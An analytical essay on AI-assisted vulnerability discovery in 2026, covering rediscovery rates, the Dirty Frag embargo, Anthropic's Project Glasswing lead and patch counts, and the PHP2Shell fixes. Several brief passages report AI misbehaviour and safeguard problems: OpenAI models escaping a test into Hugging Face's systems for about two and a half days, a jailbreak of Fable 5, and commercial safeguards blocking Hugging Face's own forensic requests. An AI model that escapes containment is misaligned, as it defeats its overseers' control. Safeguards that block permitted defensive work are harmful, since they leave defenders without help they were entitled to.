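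A lead helps defenders most when attackers would find the flaw eventually but not soon. If attackers find it within hours, defenders have no time to write a fix. If attackers would never have found it, fixing it early gains nothing, and the patch shows them where it was. For people who patch slowly, a fix helps only if attackers were more likely to find the flaw by themselves than to learn of it from the patch. Eric Rescorla raised a similar doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), where he questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile at all.

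### Estimates from before AI

The best evidence on flaws that people deliberately keep secret comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016, and found that over half relied on flaws that were still not publicly known. The flaws stayed secret for an estimated 6.9 years on average, based on a survival analysis that accounts for those still secret. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

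Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of such a stockpile outsiders find in a given time. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. Over the whole 14 years it was 40%. The yearly figure is rough, because its standard deviation (6.79 percentage points) is larger than the median.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate by counting duplicate reports. It looked at 2,679 serious flaws reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that a separate party had also reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure rests on two duplicates. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

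Counting duplicate reports should, if anything, have given the lower figure. People rarely report a flaw again once the patch is public, so the count misses later rediscoveries, and some projects don't record duplicates at all. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for about two years when two teams found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The difference more likely comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The RAND group collected flaws used in working exploits, probably much like those an intelligence agency would keep. Reports to software makers cover a wider range, and many come from people running similar tools, especially fuzzers, which feed a program junk input until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart noted that fuzzing often finds different flaws than people find by hand. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when Google's own fuzzers and an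 outsider both found it, since attackers can run fuzzers too.

Easier flaws also attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug reports, gave Herr and colleagues a duplicate rate of 16.9% for its most severe category and 28.1% for the next. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied Chromium and Firefox, suggests that people tend to find and fix the easy flaws while a version is still in development, so the flaws left in the finished version are harder to find. RAND's rate therefore suits flaws that take rare skill to find, while the duplicate counts suit flaws that common tools find. As AI models improve, common tools can find more of the flaws that once took rare skill.

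The table converts these rates into the chance that a second party finds a flaw within a given time, assuming a constant rate. The last row comes from a single case in 2026.

| Evidence | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's exploits (5.76% in a year) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chrome (6.9% in the first month) | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Android (13.9% in the first month) | 3.4% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
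| One payment flaw, 2026 (ten more reports in six weeks) | 81% | 96% | over 99% |

At the old rates of rediscovery, a flaw was fairly likely to stay secret during the two weeks it might take to write a fix. A week's lead helped defenders little, because attackers were unlikely to find the flaw that week.

The last row describes a website that accepted forged payment confirmations, so a buyer could get a $5,000 item for free. A security researcher reported the flaw in late April 2026 and learned that ten other people had reported it since March, yet the company still hadn't fixed it. One flaw can't establish a typical rate, and people tell this story because it is extreme. But the count leaves out anyone who found the flaw without reporting it, and anyone who planned to exploit it had a reason to keep quiet.

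### Many searchers with the same tools

Duplicates have also become routine on the private list that receives security reports for the Linux kernel. Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on the list, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day by spring 2026. Tarreau said most of the recent reports were correct, and that the list received duplicates from different people every day, which had never happened before.

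In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. New kernel documentation warns that several researchers often find a bug on the same day when they use AI. Torvalds said AI-detected bugs are practically by definition not secret, so there is little point in handling them on a private list. If other projects adopt that view, AI-found flaws will no longer be kept secret for any period.

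Some of this duplication would have happened even if the tools had nothing in common. When people pick flaws at random from a fixed pool, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so about 20 times as many reports would produce about 400 times as many matches. Similar tools make matches even more likely. Both effects shorten the time a flaw stays secret, so it hardly matters to a defender which is larger.

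Nobody seems to have published a measure of how much different models' findings overlap in a live search. The closest is a small test. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, with three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of its 18 attempts, covering three of the six flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, never did. The scorers checked the answers by hand and gave no credit for a different flaw in the same file.

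GPT-5.5's attempts cost $61, or about $20 for each flaw it found. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 at the time, so defenders with Mythos Preview may have been the only ones able to find about half of these flaws, rather than all of them, at least compared with attackers who knew which code to examine. The sample is too small to rank the models, since chance could easily produce five successes against one. A model that fails three times to find a flaw might also find it with more attempts, and an attacker can afford hundreds.

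### When a hint is enough

Attackers often have clues about where to look for a flaw. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described how somebody was probing a website for a type of flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a security patch for it for discussion (Willison 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security*). He then tested how much an attacker needed to know, and found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

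The timing of the probes may have been a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try this common type of attack on websites. The experiment with agents is stronger evidence, although it involved one flaw and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer when he chose the hint. If the result holds more widely, developers can reveal a flaw by discussing it in general terms, before any patch exists to compare with the old code.

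People have long used hints in the same way. Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that anyone who followed the work of Silvanovich and Tavis Ormandy, another well-known bug hunter, could guess that Microsoft's malware scanner had more flaws to find. AI agents make such guesses easier to follow up.

### The Dirty Frag embargo

An embargo is the clearest real example of a lead of a few days. A limited group knows about the flaw, all of them are preparing a fix, and they have agreed when the secrecy will end. In May 2026, the embargo on a pair of Linux flaws known as Dirty Frag lasted only a few hours.

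Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, reported the two Dirty Frag flaws to the Linux kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, just as Copy Fail was becoming public, and also sent patches to the mailing list for Linux networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Like Copy Fail, Dirty Frag gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. The fix for one flaw entered the public networking code on 5 May. On 7 May Kim sent the details to a private list where Linux distributions coordinate patches. The embargo was to run until 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Also on 7 May, an unrelated third party published details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then published everything with the distributions' agreement. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw limited attacks within 24 hours.

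The iTnews headline attributes the embargo's collapse to parallel discovery. However, SiCk (2026), who published one of the exploits in circulation, wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that it came from the public fix and not from a leak inside the embargo. If so, the distributions had agreed to keep quiet about a flaw whose fix had been public for two days.

Publishing one flaw can shorten the time a similar one stays secret. Copy Fail's fix had been public for four weeks before Theori published the details, and apparently nobody else had announced what it fixed. Someone worked out Dirty Frag from its fix in two days. One likely reason is that Copy Fail had taught people what to look for, and SiCk even named the exploit "Copy Fail 2".

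If the embargo had held, distributions could have released their patches on the day the details came out. If they would otherwise have needed five days to catch up, every system would have been open to attack during that time. With patches ready on the first day, 81% of systems with a half-life of 2.1 days would have been patched by the end of the fifth day, compared with 8% of systems with a half-life of 43 days.

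An embargo can still work if the fix stays private until people can install it. That is difficult for Linux, whose developers discuss and test changes in public, and easier for closed-source software such as Windows. It is easiest for a cloud service that fixes its own servers, because outsiders may never see the patch.

The flaw must also be hard enough to find that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. At Android's old rate, a second party would find a flaw during a five-day embargo about 2% of the time. At the payment flaw's rate, this would happen 70% of the time. Before agreeing to an embargo, developers could therefore run widely available models on the affected code. If those models find the flaw quickly, developers should probably assume attackers have it too and publish a mitigation at once.

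### Whether flaws run out

Ablon and Bogart gave two possible explanations for low rediscovery rates, and both could be true. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. If flaws are numerous, fixing one hardly slows an attacker, who can look for another. A lead would then help only if defenders could use it to fix most of them.

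The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total stock of flaws. If two teams each find 20 flaws in a program and ten of them match, the program probably had about 40, but if only one matches, it probably had about 400. Teams with similar tools match more often, which makes this estimate too low. The duplicates on the Linux list suggest that today's tools keep finding the same limited set of flaws, which is bad for secrecy but somewhat encouraging about the size of the stock.

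Before AI, the number of undiscovered flaws fell slowly even in a carefully maintained system. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) followed the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. Of the 140 flaws reported, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A fitted model implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. Half of the old flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to surface.

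Reports don't record how hard people searched, so some of the decline might reflect less searching. Rescorla had found no clear decline for three of four other operating systems, though Ozment and Schechter argued that his database often gave the wrong date for a flaw's first appearance. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure, but newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

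Flaws last for years in other projects too. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects had been in the code before somebody fixed them. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. The average was also rising as the code got older, and the introduction of fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory errors, which fuzzers are good at finding. A new automatic tool may therefore not find most of the remaining flaws, although AI models can find many that fuzzers can't.

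An analysis published by the venture fund Pebblebed found that about 125,000 Linux kernel bugs, most of them presumably not security flaws, had stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. The share found within a year rose from 0% in 2010 to 69% in 2022. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, since the longest-lived recent bugs are still hidden and so missing from the data.

New code keeps adding flaws, so their number never reaches zero, but it can fall a lot. A project that adds 20 flaws a year, each lasting four years on average, contains about 80 at any time. If AI cuts the average life to six months, the project will contain about ten. To reach that number, its developers have to fix 70 old flaws on top of the usual 20 a year. A team that fixes one flaw every 14 days would need 980 days for the old ones, so it could fix two of them during a 30-day lead.

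Some projects are in that first wave now. According to Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. Curl seems to be past its first wave, since Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. That is a good sign for small, well-maintained programs, but a stronger model may find flaws that every earlier one missed. Each new model could therefore start another wave, and early access has its best chance of helping then, if there are few enough flaws to fix in time.

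For new code, developers can avoid the patching delay by checking each change with a strong model before release and fixing the flaws it finds, so users never run the flawed version. The model only needs to be about as good as the attackers'.

Patches can also introduce new flaws. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, quotes a message in which Kim traced another Linux flaw to the Dirty Frag patch of 5 May. The patch had accidentally opened a new route to the same kind of attack, and the flaw stayed in the main source code for about nine days.

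## What happened when selected defenders got a better model first

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders a strong model early. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. The test had no control group. Anthropic picked companies that build important software, and they were probably already better than average at fixing it. Other firms were scanning their own code with public models in the same months. The published counts give a rough idea of how many flaws people fixed during the lead, but nobody knows how many they would have fixed without it.

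### How long the lead lasted

On 9 June, 63 days after the launch, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. This forced both out of public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Aspen Digital (2026), a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the department acted because of a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and lifted the controls on 30 June.

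The selected defenders had a 63-day lead over attackers who needed an Anthropic model of this class. Their lead over attackers with other tools was shorter or longer.

| What an attacker could use | Available from | Lead from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Older public models with good supporting software, for some flaws | Before the launch | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | April | Under a month |
| Fable 5, for those who could defeat its safeguards | 9 June | 63 days |
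| GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | About the end of August | Nearly five months |

The table's first row is based on work that Aspen Digital describes. The security researcher Niels Provos reproduced Mythos Preview findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, using a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and workspace. The security company Aisle makes a similar claim for some open-source code. Reproducing a known finding is easier than discovering a new one, so this doesn't prove that attackers would have found the same flaws. But it suggests that defenders had a smaller advantage in finding flaws than in writing exploits. Epoch AI interpreted the benchmarks the same way.

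Attackers use the best tool they can get, so defenders' lead on any task is the shortest one in the table for a model that can do that task. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 built about three-quarters as many exploits as Mythos Preview. So for much of the work, defenders were a few weeks ahead of a determined attacker with access to GPT-5.5.

A public release with safeguards also doesn't help all defenders equally. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aspen Digital recounts that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, so its staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

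### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic used the lead to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The results below are as of 22 May, 45 days after the launch. The figures for all severities come from dashboard text reproduced on Openwall's mailing list, and the figures for serious flaws come from Anthropic.

| Step | All severities | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 6,202 |
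| Checked by reviewers | Not given | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | Not given | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as real and serious | Not given | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Most of the candidates did not reach a maintainer in that time. Reviewers hadn't yet looked at 4,450 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Of the 1,596 reports it did send, 1,129 were unchecked and went to maintainers who had asked for everything without review.

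One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine and set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The dashboard counts the flaw as "patched upstream" because the library's developers have fixed it, though Anthropic notes that this doesn't mean many people have the patch.

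Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw probably leaves out the 455 flaws still waiting for a patch. A fairer estimate divides the total waiting time, including theirs, by the number of patches. The 75 patched flaws waited 14 days on average, or 1,050 days in total. If the other 455 had been with their maintainers for ten days on average, they add 4,550 days, and dividing the total of 5,600 days by 75 patches gives an average fix time of about 75 days. If they had waited 20 days on average, the estimate rises to about 135 days. This calculation assumes that an unpatched flaw is equally likely to be patched in any week. It also counts only the patches Anthropic knew about, and Anthropic thinks it missed some.

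Later figures suggest that even 135 days was optimistic for the whole group. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches by early September. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, only about 26% of those 1,596 reports had a patch more than three months later. With an average fix time of 135 days, more than half would have had one. The group includes many minor flaws and unchecked reports, so maintainers may well have fixed the serious flaws faster. But the 90-day window, the first reason Anthropic had given for the low number of patches, had ended for most of the May reports.

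### The November count and its critics

Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Project Glasswing's critics comes from counting different things. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one line for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each line starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later use to check the published details.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
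|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 (ledger) | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | Not given | 202 | 217 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity uses the ledger to show that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but recorded only 15 more fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries, of which 5,276 remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and had received reports of another 4,866. Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193.

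The dashboard gives a better picture, with 208 new patches over the same two months. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sources and concludes that the 217 are a subset of the 629. The dashboard counts a patch whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The ledger's status probably lags, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. VulnCheck's sharp tone may be because it sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, but its numbers match the ledger.

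Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported. That understates the share maintainers will eventually fix, because more than half of the reports went out after early September and many had been waiting only a few weeks.

Anthropic's main explanation is a shortage of people to check findings. Poireault reports that on 8 October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The November dashboard supports this. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route. Some of the others are duplicates, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the rest.

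To get round the shortage, Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects and whose results they sort themselves. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. Garrity objects to moving the checking to maintainers in this way. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had looked at 34 of 45 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Reports on a typical project would probably include more real vulnerabilities, because curl is already so heavily checked.

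Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. Outside firms produced that rate by checking 6,376 findings, about 17% of all candidates. It counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether the model describes true faults in the code, but a poor measure of whether maintainers will find its reports useful, and the curl results suggest that many won't.

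Severity ratings have a similar problem. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among findings with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A short lead leaves time to fix only the most dangerous flaws, and ratings that put nine in ten flaws near the top don't help much in choosing them.

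Garrity seems to have misread the ledger's count of duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600. He took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic delayed its reports, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The 18 flaws in his earlier review that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of rediscovery. In one case that VulnCheck describes, the company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it. Users benefited from these fixes, but the restricted model wasn't needed for them.

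Another critic, the security writer Bruce Schneier, complained in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The complaint about data was fair. The ledger had been public since 22 May, but nobody can learn anything from a hash until Anthropic publishes the details behind it. Schneier gave no data for his claim that Mythos was no better. The reproduced findings support that claim, but Mozilla's results count against it.

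By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity credits to Anthropic. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let outsiders read its database. Early fixes may have kept attackers out, but the exploitation rate for all CVEs is only about 1.4%, and most of these flaws are recent. Without a control group, there is no way to tell how many attacks the programme prevented.

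### Companies that fixed their own code

Companies that searched their own software closed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, nearly three times as many as maintainers had patched by 22 May from all of Anthropic's open-source reports. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid staff who run the scan, judge the results, write the fix and ship it. The browser then updates itself on most users' machines.

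Firefox also offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In an earlier search of Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, Mozilla found less than a tenth as many flaws. That search had presumably already found some of the easier ones, which makes the later result more impressive. But Mozilla may have spent more on the second search and had learned from the first, so the better model may not explain the whole increase.

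Anthropic said that after a month, its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't give a total for how many were fixed, and Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco patch quietly. The volume of patches suggests that many were fixed. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing.

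Larger releases may help with deployment, because installing one update with 50 fixes takes a customer roughly as much effort as installing one with ten. This is true only when the fixes arrive together and the update doesn't break anything, and it doesn't help customers who wouldn't install the update anyway.

The result that most weakens the case for early access comes from a public model. In May Anthropic opened a test version of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In three weeks companies used it with Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. The figure has no denominator or breakdown by severity, so many of the flaws may have been minor. Still, these companies had no capability lead, and even in November their patches outnumbered the open-source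 patches from Anthropic's reports by more than three to one.

Anthropic has since moved towards wider access. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

### Other programmes for early access

The policy behind Glasswing is differential access, which means controlling who gets a capable model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Proposals in 2025 set out three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk models widely, offer riskier ones to vetted users, and limit the most dangerous ones to a few users. Within each level, they would weigh how well a defender could use the model safely and how many other people its work protects. Software suppliers rate highly on both. A rural hospital may be critical but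 unable to use the model, so it would get help through a security service.

Glasswing is close to the strictest level. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 looked similar, but OpenAI made it at the US government's request, starting on 26 June with about 20 partners the government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared the model for a broad release on 8 July, so the partners had the model about 12 days early. There seems to be no public count of what they fixed in that time.

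OpenAI's September offer to the public sector aims to give more defenders access to AI tools, rather than a head start. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes free licences, half-price usage and extra support for people who defend the systems of federal, state, local and tribal governments.

The US government set out its own scheme in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days and help it select trusted partners who get the models early. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days of government access, and companies had asked for 14. The order rules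 out any mandatory licence.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' own lead. The government therefore gets the model before the companies that could fix the flaws.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They didn't publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public couldn't learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for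 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it also stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

This makes it hard to say how companies have used the framework. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a phased release on 3 September, but a company can phase a release for reasons unrelated to the framework. The Center for American Progress argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic's models showed other developers what could happen to them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a product under undisclosed criteria. Neither argument directly addresses whether a lead protects anyone. But if outsiders don't know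 who the partners are, they can't check whether those partners fixed anything.

### What a lead of days would have achieved

The timing formula gave zero protection for any lead shorter than the fix time because it used a single fix time for every flaw. Real fix times vary, and some patches come out early. If patches appear at a constant rate a (one divided by the average fix time) and systems install them at a constant rate b (0.693 divided by the half-life), the share of systems protected after a lead of L days is

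1 − (b × e^(−aL) − a × e^(−bL))/(b − a)

The table applies this to two cases. In the first, a company takes 14 days on average to fix its own code, and its users' software updates automatically, with the number of unpatched users halving every 2.1 days. In the second, an open-source project takes 135 days on average, and the number of unpatched users halves every 43 days.

| Lead | Where the length comes from | Own code, automatic updates | Open-source project, ordinary users |
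|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | A week's head start | 25% | 0.3% |
| 12 days | The GPT-5.6 preview | 46% | 0.8% |
| 30 days | The most the government can have under the order | 85% | 4% |
| 63 days | Glasswing until Fable 5 | 99% | 15% |
| 140 days | Glasswing until GLM-5.3, roughly | Over 99% | 43% |

These figures are optimistic for defenders. They are calculated as if whoever has to write the fix learns of the flaw on the first day of the lead, but Anthropic had reported only 7% of its candidates after 45 days. They also leave out attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch.

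If Glasswing had lasted only a week, it would have done almost nothing for the open-source projects, because reviewers would barely have started and the average maintainer would have had no report to act on. Mozilla might have gained something, since scanning takes much less time than fixing and its users update quickly, though 271 fixes in a week would strain any team. Companies using Claude Security would have lost nothing if nobody had got a lead, because they were using the public model. At their May pace, they would have patched about 700 flaws with it in that week.

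The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 12 days, long enough for a company such as Mozilla to protect almost half its users from a typical flaw, assuming it had preview access and started at once. Twelve days was far too short for patches that administrators have to install by hand.

The government's 30 days could reduce protection. If a rival's release ends the lead after 63 days regardless, and officials keep the model to themselves for the first 30, partners have only 33 days left. Protection then falls from 99% to 88% for the company that fixes its own code, and from 15% to 5% for the open-source project. Those 30 days would still help defenders if agencies used the model to find flaws and told the makers immediately. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and patches, and the administration announced one, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Aspen Digital found too little public detail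 about how Gold Eagle would validate and prioritize patches to judge whether it could do that.

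## Where the delay sits: case reports from vendors, maintainers and operators

The fix times of 14 and 135 days in that calculation cover confirming a flaw, writing a fix and releasing it. The half-lives cover testing, installing and restarting. Different people do these jobs one after another, so speeding up one job does little good if the result waits in a queue for the next.

The table gives each job's duration where someone has reported it. Some of the figures come from two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The PHP project fixed both in October 2026.

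| Job | Reported duration |
|---|---|
| Confirming | Over 19 months for the main PHP flaw, from the first signs in 2024 to proof in August 2026 |
| Fixing | 9 days for Copy Fail; 71 days for the PHP flaws, including preparing the release |
| Releasing | 19 days (median) from source code to browser for Firefox; at least 29 days for Copy Fail to reach Linux distributions |
| Testing | About seven days for Windows Autopatch to offer a patch to 90% of devices |
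| Installing | About three weeks for half of the machines with a flaw already under attack |
| Restarting | Up to four weeks for Cloudflare's edge machines |

These figures come from different flaws and organisations, so adding them up wouldn't give a typical total. The last three jobs also overlap. Scanners mostly detect when a machine stops being vulnerable, so the three weeks for installing include any time the owners spent testing.

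### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two flaws, which researchers call PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that they affected servers running PHP 5.4 or later. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds part of the language's development, gave an unusually frank account of the delay in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

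A PHP developer found the first signs of the main flaw in 2024 while repairing a problem from an outside audit. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, giving attackers a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on one. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, so other work came first, and the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

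The deadlock ended when the security firm Calif built an attack. Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Fixing it then became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the report |
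|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI each report the fault | 0 |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack it | 13 |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more | 38 |
| 17 October | First known attack attempts | 67 |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers leak | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patch | 71 |
| 19 November | PHP repairs a gap in the October fix | 100 |

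A better bug-finder wouldn't have saved any time in 2024, because a person had already found the flaw. The developers lacked proof that it was dangerous. Wiz's researchers, quoted by Krebs, wrote that building the attack took a series of steps near the limit of what people could do, and that AI models had made this easier. The models' ability to write exploits usually helps attackers more than defenders, but here it got the flaw fixed.

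A capability lead probably played little part. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the August reports with showing how serious the fault was. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026), OpenAI said Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to help identify one of the flaws. The US government had cleared that model for broad release three weeks before the audit began, so attackers could have been using it too, though its safeguards would presumably have hindered them.

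The fix then took 71 days, although several people worked on it full time and, towards the end, around the clock and through weekends. Those days also gave the biggest web hosts time to get the patch before the public did (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). Even a lead as long as Glasswing's 63 days would have ended before the release.

The secrecy broke down at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the two CVE numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. The PHP project moved the release forward by a day but couldn't publish at once, because the packages weren't ready. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable versions, according to EconoTimes'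 *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, then published it several hours early. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. The official release came at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, nearly 23 hours after the leak.

Operators had nothing to install during those hours, so many took their sites offline. Krebs cites a Reuters report that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline. Dutch authorities, the operator of Finland's state job site and the European Patent Office all restricted public services, according to EconoTimes. Nintendo also took services down (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). Cloudflare had filter rules running by 03:02 UTC, more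 than ten hours before the patch, but they protected only sites that use Cloudflare. Taking a site offline is crude, but it works for any version of PHP and owners can do it without anyone else's help.

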